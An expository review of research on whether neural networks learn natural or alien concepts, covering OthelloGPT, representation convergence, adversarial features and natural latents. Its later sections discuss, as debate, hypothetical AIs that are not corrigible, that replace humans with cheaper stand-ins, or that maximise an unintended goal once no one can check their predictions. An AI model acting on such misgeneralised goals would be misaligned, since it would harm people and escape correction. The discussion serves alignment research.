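A similar dispute concerns the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million weights that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Although it was never shown a board, researchers could read the state of each square from its internal activity with linear probes. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using that representation to find the legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding to seven language models, which recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and represented it in similar ways.

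On the other side, Vafa and colleagues cite 2024 work by the pseudonymous jylin04 and others, who looked at how OthelloGPT computes the board and found a "bag of heuristics". One such rule might be "if the last move was A4 and B4 has an opposing disc with one of mine behind it, then B4 has flipped". A large collection of these rules covers most positions without containing the general rule for flipping discs. Nikankin and colleagues reported a similar result for arithmetic in language models, so models don't always learn a compact algorithm, even for addition.

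These findings can be reconciled. A network can represent the board, a natural concept, and still compute it using a long list of special cases. It can also represent the board without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a representation of the board in a single-layer network, but only deeper networks used it to choose moves.

Vafa's own tests on Othello gave mixed results. The transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But on the inductive bias probe, it was no better than an untrained network at treating identical boards alike. It also tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves, as if it had kept only the information about the board that its training task requires. But when the researchers trained it to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a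 network trained from scratch. It had evidently learned something about the board that was useful for more than choosing legal moves.

### Why the law was easier to learn in one task

In modular addition, if the answer is 13, then 14 is as wrong as 90, and a rule of thumb that works for some pairs of numbers doesn't help with the rest. A network can realistically either memorize a table of answers or learn the real rule, and weight decay penalizes the table heavily. Orbits are smooth, so crude methods do well. Predicting that a planet will stay at its last position gives an error about 650 times smaller than predicting its average position. A network can predict orbits almost perfectly by adding small corrections to a crude method, and the error that remains does little to push training toward replacing the whole method with a more elegant one. Weight decay can't fully explain the difference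 between the two cases, because Vafa and colleagues used it for orbits too.

The inputs also matter. Both networks started with unordered tokens and had to learn which ones were neighbours. The addition network had 113 tokens, and the orbit network had 7,000 for each axis. Liu and colleagues got a far better map of positions when they cut the number of bins to 128.

Physics itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer that was trained on oscillators, such as weights on springs, and computes the *matrix exponential*, the standard tool for such systems. These oscillators obey linear equations, and one formula gives their later state from any starting state.

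The contrast between the two tasks also comes partly from how researchers tested the networks. The addition network passed because it got unseen sums right and because researchers could find the algorithm inside it. The orbit network also made correct predictions for solar systems it had never seen, but it failed when researchers asked for a new output. The studies of modular addition did not include a comparable test. A network that adds on circles might do badly if someone fine-tuned it to compare two numbers or multiply them.

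Liu suggests training on a wider range of tasks. Ellipses work for a planet and its sun but fail for chaotic systems, such as three stars that pull on one another, whereas Newton's law covers both. If a network had to predict both kinds of motion, ellipses, the simplest rival to Newton's law, would no longer fit all its training data. The network might then learn Newton's law without any stronger bias towards simplicity.

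## Image classifiers: shared representations and patterns people cannot see

The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer mechanisms can do all of them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this already affects large networks, and that networks trained on pictures and those trained on text are converging on one way of representing the world.

That would support the view that trained AIs learn natural mechanisms. But image classifiers also provide some of the best evidence for exotic mechanisms. They rely partly on patterns in photographs that no person can see, and classifiers with different designs rely on much the same patterns.

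Nobody has a formula for "dog", so researchers can't look for one inside a classifier the way they looked for trigonometry inside the networks that add. They mostly compare networks with each other, or change the images and see how the classifier's answers change.

### Comparing two networks

A network turns each input into one list of numbers per layer, and these lists are its *representations* of the input. It makes more sense to compare two networks by which inputs get similar lists in each than to compare their lists number by number. The lists may differ in length, and two networks of the same design that start from different random weights end up using their numbers differently.

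Word embeddings are the easiest case. Suppose one two-dimensional embedding puts "cat" at an angle of 10°, "dog" at 30° and "car" at 100°, while another puts them at 200°, 220° and 290°. The coordinates have nothing in common, but the angles between the words are identical. Moschella and colleagues made use of this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). They chose a set of anchor words a₁ to a_K and described every word x by its similarity to each anchor:

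r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_K))

Here cos(x, a) is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. With "dog" as the only anchor, "cat" gets 0.94 and "car" gets 0.34 in both of the embeddings above. Real word embeddings from separate training runs have different raw coordinates but match closely in this form. According to Huh and colleagues, the method also allowed the first half of a network trained on English to work with the second half of one trained on French. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a related finding that a rotation or reflection can line up the word embeddings of different languages. But all of these embeddings come from sentences people wrote, so the match could reflect how people talk as much as how the world is.

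For larger networks, Huh and colleagues mainly used *mutual nearest neighbours*. Take n inputs. For each input i, find the k inputs that network A places closest to it, then do the same for network B, and count how many the two lists share:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Two networks with identical neighbours score 1. Unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

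An older measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), uses every pair of inputs, near or far. For each network, one makes a table of how similar the representations of every two inputs are, and subtracts the averages. If the resulting tables are K and L, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

which is a kind of correlation between the tables. CKA is strict about things that hardly matter, such as exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. Huh and colleagues tried it first and saw only a very weak trend, which is one reason they switched to neighbours.

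### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The first experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image networks on 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that did well on a wide range of other visual tasks represented similar sets of photographs as close to each other, while the representations of weak networks varied much more.

The second experiment compared vision networks with language models. The researchers gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to a vision network and their captions to a language model, then checked whether each picture's nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. Most of these networks had learned from pictures alone or text alone. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision networks more closely. The highest score was only 0.16, which means that fewer than two in ten neighbours were shared. Huh and colleagues leave open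 whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Under this hypothesis, pictures and captions are like two kinds of shadow, and a network that learns enough about either should end up with the same model of the world behind them.

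They prove a version of this for an idealised world. Let P(a, b) be the probability that events a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) the probabilities of each event. One common kind of training teaches a network to tell pairs that occur together from random pairs. At its optimum, the representations f satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

If red and orange appear together fifty times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is log 50, whether the learner counts pixels or words. The proof assumes that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true of real photographs and captions. They still found something like the predicted result for colours. A map of colours based on which ones lie close together in photographs looks roughly like a map based on a language model's colour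 words, and both resemble a map of how similar the colours look to people.

Some critics accept the convergence but reject the Platonic reading of it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks converge. Harder and more varied tasks leave fewer solutions, and larger networks can get closer to the best solution, if there is one. The third reason is simplicity bias. A network with a billion weights could fit its data in a needlessly complicated way that no other network shares, but they think a preference for simple fits prevents this, and they expect that preference to grow with network size. So they use the first step of the simplicity argument to explain convergence. But their experiments didn't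 measure simplicity, and either of the other causes could produce convergence too. They also mention that networks may converge because researchers like designs that imitate people and that run well on the available chips.

### How much of the similarity survives

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways large networks can look similar by chance. Wide networks represent each input as a long list of numbers, and when the test uses few inputs, CKA comes out well above zero even if those numbers are random. Depth also matters, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 40 layers give 1,600. Larger networks are usually both wider and deeper, so they could seem to converge as they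 grow even if they were not converging.

Their remedy was to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, repeat the whole analysis many times, and count only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and looked at how closely similarity followed the language model's ability:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, before correction | After correction |
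|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one set of points fits onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in shared neighbours persisted, but most of the trend in the other measures disappeared. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

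In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that the surviving similarity is substantial. A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only a few cars, so a car's nearest neighbours will be other cars or vehicles in almost any sensible representation. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision network, but a caption about the same model of car for a language model. When the researchers enlarged the set from 1,024 to 15 million, the similarity score based on ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the score based on only the nearest fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

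Those scores are still thousands of times higher than chance, and ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024. But networks of the same kind, such as two vision networks, stayed far more similar under the same test. Vision-language scores also held steady when Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% of the set instead of the nearest ten inputs. They conclude that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text form the same broad categories but arrange the inputs within each category differently. Better language models and richer captions did not close the gap, and the upward trend levels off among recent language models.

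The latest re-test is slightly more favourable to the original hypothesis. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that Gröger's team had compared neighbours at short range with exact similarities at long range, so the results could not show whether range or exactness made the difference. They built a long-range measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it joins all the inputs into one tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts how many links two networks' trees share. This score also rose with ability after the correction for chance. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, the trend flattened at both short and long range. Networks therefore seem to converge to some extent on the overall arrangement of categories, but not on the exact distances.

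This is useful but limited support for the simplicity argument. It suggests that many networks will separate vehicles from animals, but not yet that they will draw the boundary of "diamond" or "harm" in the same place.

Networks that score well can also use different mechanisms. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to compute two features of its input, one easy and one hard, and got both right every time. Just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the network's activity and the hard one for about 5%. By a standard similarity measure, this network was very similar to one that computed only the easy feature. Networks that computed only hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that did easier tasks.

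So similarity scores mostly reflect the simple features, whatever else the networks compute, which makes the scores weaker evidence that simplicity shapes the whole mechanism. This may also explain why, as *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports, networks with drastically different designs and training match recordings of brain activity about equally well. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the simplest features, which almost any training would produce, may dominate such comparisons.

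### Training on labels that look wrong

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. In a photograph, the alteration can be too small to see, but it works because many tiny changes add up. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a detector adds half of these numbers and subtracts the other half. If every number moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 31. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by only about 0.5.

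Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations exploit patterns that help to classify photographs. Many researchers had treated these failures as glitches caused by too little data or by odd properties of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, say y = +1 for dogs and y = −1 for cats, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if that average stays above zero after an adversary makes the worst small change δ to every image:

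E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

If the average is 0.5 and the worst change lowers it by 0.1, the feature is robust. If the worst change lowers the average by 2, the feature is useful but *non-robust*, because the adversary can make the feature point to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

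Their main experiment went like this:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a class at random, say "cat".
3. Alter the pixels very slightly until the classifier answers "cat". A person still sees a dog.
4. Save the altered photograph with the label "cat".
5. Do this for the whole collection, and train a new classifier from scratch on the result.
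6. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs right, when guessing would give 10%, even though the new collection it was trained on looks to a person like photographs with random labels.

In a harder version, the new label followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a cat and every cat a frog. A classifier that learned from ears and tails would then call ordinary dogs cats, and would do worse than guessing. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. Ilyas and colleagues repeated both versions on a cut-down form of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs:

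| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The invisible alterations were the only useful link between the images and their new labels. What the classifiers learned from them also worked on unaltered photographs, so those photographs must contain the same patterns, and the patterns must indicate the right class.

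Networks with different designs also learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier. The similar patterns are probably why an adversarial example for one network often works on another.

These patterns are highly exotic, since they let a classifier label dogs correctly without using anything a person would recognise as a dog. Yet different learners share them, which makes them "natural" in one of the three senses. They may also be short to describe in a network's own terms, although this experiment did not measure that. Finding the same feature in many networks is therefore poor evidence that people have the concept.

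### What later work changed

Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy with random labels came from visible features. Nudging a dog towards "cat" also makes its visible features very slightly more cat-like, and a new classifier can learn from this. The objection is weaker for the fixed-rule version, because the visible features there are strong evidence against the right answer.

Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that don't fool other networks and can't be used to train a good classifier, so some adversarial examples are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful non-robust features exist and cause many of the failures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues for a different cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. The failures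 would then come more from how the network stores features and less from patterns in the photographs.

The patterns may also be less alien than they seem. The philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a machine would give to an adversarial image (*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, 2020). For most images, they did much better than chance. Buckner agrees, however, that the features are useful on real photographs and are not just accidents of one training set.

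### Texture and adversarial training

Some unintended features are visible to people. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely on texture more than shape. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people label it "cat", but these classifiers tend to label it "elephant". Elephant skin is a familiar concept, and it identifies elephants very well in ordinary photographs. The classifiers' design probably also contributes to their reliance on texture. They are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image, and such filters are well suited to detecting repeating patterns.

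Non-robust features can be removed by *adversarial training*. At each step, the training algorithm looks for the small change to each image that does the most damage, and then trains the network on the changed image:

choose the weights that minimise E[max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)]

A feature that a tiny change can reverse no longer helps, so the network learns to rely on other features. Earlier work had found that people can make more sense of the pixels to which these networks are most sensitive.

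Ilyas and colleagues then used such a network to filter a whole training set. For each training photograph, they started from an unrelated photograph and altered it until the robust network's second-to-last layer responded as it did to the original. They gave the altered image the original's label. A classifier given only ordinary training on these images was fairly robust. They concluded that vulnerability to adversarial examples comes at least partly from the data, and that adversarial training in effect gives the network a prior about which features to use.

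People supplied that prior when they decided which changes count as small. In this case simplicity alone did not produce features that people recognise, so people had to add their own standard. In some settings that standard also lowers accuracy, because it rules out features that help with classification.

A defender of the simplicity argument can reply that sorting photographs is a very narrow task. Animals have to recognise things that move, turn and pass into shadow, and fragile pixel patterns might be useless for that. Training on a wider range of tasks might rule out the rivals of the natural mechanism, as Liu suggested for orbits, but the argument then depends heavily on what the training covers.

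### World, data or design

Networks may learn similar representations of dogs because dogs really are a distinct group in the world. They may also do so because they learned from the same photographs, or because engineers built them alike. Theory supports the first explanation only under certain conditions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews proofs that networks which reach the best possible score will share a representation if the data were generated in a suitable way. Nobody knows how well real photographs meet the conditions. The result is a more qualified version of jacob_cannell's claim that there is only one optimal solution.

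Untrained networks make a good control, because any similarity between them must come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights had higher CKA scores than trained ones. Gröger's team found that CKA scores are inflated, so the comparison needs repeating with corrected neighbour scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* also found that trained models were similar before they settled on an answer, with a CKA of 0.875, and much less similar afterwards, at 0.274. This would fit with models forming similar concepts and then using them differently.

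*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models and found that design family predicted similarity better than data source or the organisation that trained the model. But designs and data tend to go together in released models. A cleaner experiment would vary them separately, by training several designs on each of several datasets, and see which change reduces the similarity more. In the 2026 comparison, three of the four models clearly grouped words on related topics, but only one clearly grouped true synonyms. This pattern looks more like a record of which words occur together in the training text than a shared grasp of meaning.

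Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of a network trained on one photograph collection to the later layers of a network trained on another. With a simple connecting layer, the hybrid still worked well, so the similarity between the networks' representations doesn't depend on training them on exactly the same photographs. However, both collections consist of pictures that people chose to take, and captions are even more obviously a human product. If the world rather than people's choices is responsible for the convergence, networks trained on footage from cameras that nobody aimed, or on radar or sonar, should also converge. Researchers could also train networks in a simulated world, where they know the true categories and can check whether the networks converge on those or on something else.

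The non-robust features need a similar test. Ilyas and colleagues used test photographs from the same collections as the training photographs. Testing on pictures from quite different cameras would help show whether the invisible patterns come from the dogs themselves, perhaps from the fine structure of fur, or from the way a collection was made. The patterns should still work on the new pictures in the first case and fail in the second.

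Even a perfect match between two networks' representations would leave it unclear what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem, which is that measures based on correlation can't show whether a representation stands for "dog" or for "dog, or anything else that activates this representation". Two networks with the second concept would match each other exactly, and on ordinary photographs they would also match a network with the first. To tell the concepts apart, researchers need inputs that fit one but not the other, like the cat with elephant skin.

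## A strong predictor that models the world as quantum fields

An exotic mechanism can also be more accurate than the natural one. The orbit network that Vafa's team trained seems to have missed Newton's law because rougher methods were good enough, but an AI might also lack a concept because it doesn't need one. Imagine an AI that predicts what people will say by calculating how all the matter in and around them will behave. It could predict a philosopher's next word without having the concept of a philosopher, just as a printer can reproduce a portrait dot by dot without representing a face.

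The example comes from a 2024 online discussion about whether advanced AIs will think in human concepts. Nobody expects to build this AI, but it is a useful limiting case because anyone who believes that AIs will learn natural concepts should be able to explain why they wouldn't model the world as quantum fields instead.

### Lethality 33

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 33, usually cited as "Lethality 33", he writes that an AI doesn't build its thoughts out of the concepts we use and that "it is utterly alien on a staggering scale".

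In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth guessed that most of the difference between Yudkowsky's outlook and his own comes from their disagreement about the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth thinks the hypothesis is probably true, so he expects a strong AI to have concepts into which most human concepts translate. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%. If the hypothesis fails badly, he thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe is a reasonable estimate.

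He reasons that nearly every plan for making AI safe relies on some human concept. An AI can't reliably follow instructions if it has no equivalent of the concepts in them. It can't be *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down, unless corrigibility is so natural a concept that even a very alien mind would have it. If it cares about keeping humans around, it cares about its own version of "human", and might replace us with something that fits that version but takes fewer resources. Researchers who look inside it would find only rough correlates of our concepts, however good their tools.

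The case above, in which no translation exists, is the extreme version. In a world without natural abstractions, Wentworth expects that a translation would exist but would be very long in the AI's internal language. If it takes a billion bits to specify "what this person wants" in the AI's terms, training has to get a great many details right, and any simpler rule that gives the same answers in training has a huge advantage.

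### The philosopher leaves the room

A commenter objected that the AI would obviously understand human concepts, since otherwise it could not talk to people or reason about them. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, replied by describing a hypothetical AI that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields. In quantum field theory, the most basic well-tested description of matter, fields fill all of space and particles are ripples in them. The AI's model includes people, because a complete simulation of a room includes whoever is in it, but the AI never uses "person" as a step in its reasoning. It could even pass an exam without understanding the questions, by simulating how the examiner's brain and hand would respond to each possible answer and giving the one that gets the highest mark.

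The commenter asked why this would matter if the AI acts just as well as one that understands us. Wentworth answered that "well" depends on the goal, and the AI represents the goal in its own terms. Suppose someone asks it to improve a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation. The AI has to represent "company" and "accept" in terms of quantum fields, and in unfamiliar situations those representations may not match what the person meant.

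Another commenter gives the example of an AI trained to predict what a wise philosopher says, in the hope that it will later give the advice the philosopher would have given. The AI predicts perfectly, but several things in its quantum field model match the philosopher's words equally well, including the sound waves in a certain part of a certain room and the state of the transistors in the computer memory that holds the philosopher's works.

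Then the philosopher leaves, or someone reuses the memory. The AI can still predict what happens in those places, but the results no longer have anything to do with moral philosophy. Training might also have produced a more tangled rule that gave the right answers only while the philosopher was present. Without the philosopher, the rule still defines some mathematical function, which a powerful AI could maximise.

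While the philosopher is present, people can check the AI's predictions against what the philosopher says. Once the philosopher is gone, there is no record of what they would have said, so nobody can spot a wrong prediction and training can't correct it.

In this example, the simplicity argument favours the exotic rule over the natural one. There are about 2⁷² ways to choose a cubic metre within ten metres of the Earth's surface and an hour in the past century, so a program that already has a map and a clock can pick one out with 72 bits. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to define "philosopher" in terms of fields, but it must be vastly more. In this AI's language, "whatever vibrates at this place and time" is therefore a shorter description than "what the philosopher thinks". The two rules agree on everything anyone has checked, as green and grue do.

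### Objections to the example

No computer could run this AI. On an ordinary computer, a general quantum simulation of n particles with two possible states each has to keep track of 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a person contains nearly 10²⁸ atoms. Both sides of the discussion accepted that the AI could not be run. A defender of natural concepts can call the example unrealistic, but can also point out that concepts are worth having because computation is limited. An AI with unlimited computation would have no reason to summarise anything.

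The commenter who was sceptical of the philosopher story made a different objection. If the AI learned its skills by predicting text, it practised translating from quantum fields into English millions of times during training. It could answer a moral question by simulating a good philosopher and reading off the reply. Engineers also routinely test models on examples kept out of training, which would expose a translation that worked only by accident.

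Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so if every text in the collection sat in the same kind of computer memory, a rule about memory would pass the test too. But a large collection gives the model very little reason to learn where each document is stored. A list of separate locations for a million documents would take about 72 million bits and would not help predict the next document, whereas a general account of how writers choose their words helps predict all of them.

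The sceptic also thought the example was really about omniscience. The AI goes wrong because it knows so much about the physical world that it can match the training answers using irrelevant facts. An omniscient AI could do that with ordinary human concepts, and an AI with alien concepts need not be omniscient. The sceptic expected such a failure to show up as worse predictions on new data, which the company would notice and pay to fix. That seems right for ordinary predictions, but it doesn't help with questions such as what people would approve of if they understood a plan, because the correct answer may never exist in any dataset.

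A third commenter pointed out that an AI with no access to human concepts couldn't read our physics books. It would have to rediscover science through slow experiments, and people could unplug it in the meantime. This is a good argument against a complete failure of translation in any AI that learns from us, but it is weaker against partial failures, which are more plausible anyway. For example, nineteenth-century doctors sorted patients into diseases by their symptoms. An AI with a detailed model of the immune system might sort the same patients quite differently, without simulating quantum fields. The quantum-field example therefore shows that a strong predictor *could* lack our concepts, but it is little evidence about how likely a realistic one is to lack them.

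### Why concepts might be shared

The natural abstraction hypothesis, that many kinds of mind will share most high-level concepts, is an attempt to answer that question. *Abstractions* here are summaries that keep only the information useful for prediction. In comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical post, Wentworth explained that a system can always do without natural abstractions, but it may need exponentially more computation or training data if it reasons at a lower level, and it will make mistakes if it uses a summary that doesn't fit the world. He expects efficient, correct reasoning to go through natural abstractions.

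Nate Soares, who worked on a similar idea at MIRI, uses the example of a box of gas to explain why a much smarter mind might still share our concepts. Someone with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and unlimited computing power could predict how fast a particular particle will be moving after a very long time. For everyone else, tiny uncertainties grow until the only useful fact left is the average energy, which gives a standard probability distribution for the particle's speed. Being somewhat smarter doesn't help, because there is no slightly better concept between average energy and a perfect simulation. The hope is that "tree" and "window" are a little like energy in this respect.

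In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell give another argument, based on how people learn words. A one-megabyte image file has 8 million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images. A rule for "contains a dog" has to answer yes or no for each of them. If a learner had to consider every such rule, it would need about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ labelled examples to find the right one. In practice, people need between one and five. They must therefore do nearly all the learning before they see any labelled examples, by noticing patterns that other people also notice, even though no two people have seen the same dogs.

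This is convincing about people, but people have very similar brains, so it can't show that a different kind of mind would notice the same patterns. For AIs, Wentworth and Lorell cite the convergence between networks that Huh's team measured. In the 2024 discussion, a commenter brought up sparse autoencoders, tools that split a language model's internal activity into many separate features. Researchers had used them to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude Sonnet, close to features for Alcatraz and San Francisco. A researcher who had done the same work on GPT-4 thought people were making too much of this. A feature in the older model GPT-2 appeared to stand for the word "stop", but most uses of the word didn't activate it. It responded to "don't stop" and "won't stop". When the GPT-4 team replaced some of the model's activity with a reconstruction from 16 million features, the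 model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell have tried to define exactly which concepts different minds should share. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't directly observed itself, such as the bias of a coin or the temperature of a gas. A latent Λ is a *natural latent* over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

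The first is *mediation*. Once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is *redundancy*. You can work out Λ from either part alone, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In practice the second condition holds only approximately. H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after seeing one part, should both be small. Mediation ensures that Λ includes all the information the parts share, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else. Temperature meets both conditions for two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either part, and once you know the temperature, knowing how the molecules move in one part doesn't help you predict how they move in the other.

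Now take a coin of unknown bias, flip it 1,000 times, and let the first 500 flips be X₁ and the rest X₂. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The first half will contain about 350 heads, give or take 10, so it puts the bias at 0.70 with a typical error of 0.02. The second half does equally well. If you don't know the bias, seeing 361 heads in the first half changes what you expect from the second. If you do know it, the 361 heads are irrelevant. Other summaries of the flips fail at least one of the conditions:

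| Candidate for Λ | Are the halves independent given it? | Can you recover it from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the coin | Yes | Approximately |
| Whether the coin favours heads | No | Nearly always |
| Complete record of the first half | Yes | Not from the second half |
| Exact number of heads in all 1,000 flips | No | No |

In the last row, knowing the total number of heads makes the two halves completely dependent on each other. If the total is 703 and the first half had 361 heads, the second half had exactly 342. This is surprising because the number of heads seems to be almost the same thing as the bias. *Natural Latents: The Math* has a similar example with dice. The subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this kind of excess precision.

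Some systems have no natural latent. If there are only three coin flips, and each flip is a separate part, no single flip can reveal the bias. A latent that you can recover from the first flip contains at most one bit, so it has to be equivalent to the result of that flip, which the other two flips don't determine.

Dogs are harder to handle than coins because you can't tell from one atom whether it belongs to a dog, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. Wentworth and Lorell instead compare large groups of dogs. Two random groups of a thousand will give nearly the same picture of what dogs are generally like, including that they usually have four legs, even though some individuals have three. This covers what dogs have in common, but not yet how anyone recognises a single dog from its parts. You can recognise one from a small random sample of its atoms, perhaps 2%, but the obvious definition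 based on this fails because some artificial codes let you read a message from any 2% of their parts but learn nothing from any single part. Wentworth described this as an active topic of research.

### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is certain to translate from one mind into another. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same environment, with latents Λ_A and Λ_B. The theorem makes these assumptions:

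1. Alice and Bob agree on how to divide some observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and assign exactly the same probabilities to them.
2. In Alice's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_A.
3. In Bob's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_B.

Then Alice can be certain that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent.

Both directions have short proofs. By assumption 3, Bob's latent Λ_B carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice can recover her latent from either part alone, then it is shared information, so someone who knows Λ_B can work it out. In the other direction, Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his latent, since the two parts are trivially independent given X₁. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it is a function of X₁. By the same argument it is a function of X₂, so it meets the redundancy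 condition.

The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂ bits, then Bob's latent determines Alice's to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, with all biases equally likely beforehand. Both batches have the same majority, heads or tails, unless the coin is very close to fair, and on average one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is zero and the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

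Bob could be the quantum-field AI. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two distant parts of a gas, Alice's latent is the temperature, and Bob tracks every molecule in between. Bob's latent makes the two parts independent, so the temperature must be a function of it. In this sense, the exotic concept always determines the natural one.

Wentworth's argument needs more than that, though. The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it doesn't limit the function's length, and his optimism about alignment depended on short translations. It also doesn't show that Bob ever computes the function or uses the result. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons, which the proof doesn't cover, to expect AIs to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that carries everything one part reveals about the other, so a system with limited memory should tend to keep that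 and drop the rest. It is also the largest summary that can still be recovered if either part is lost, which should suit systems that can't rely on any single input.

The assumption of equal predictions is a bigger problem. It is false for AIs that predict better than we do, and those are the AIs whose concepts we mostly worry about. In the comments on *Natural Latents*, the post that accompanied the paper, Wentworth acknowledged that the theorems don't always hold when Alice and Bob agree only approximately, although he thought other versions might avoid the problem. One commenter on his 2024 post rejected the natural abstraction hypothesis for this reason. A four-year-old may think that governments do bad things because they contain evil people. An adult can understand this theory and predict what the child will say, but would never use it to run a country. If our concepts have built-in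 errors of this kind, an AI will need different ones to predict accurately, even if it understands ours.

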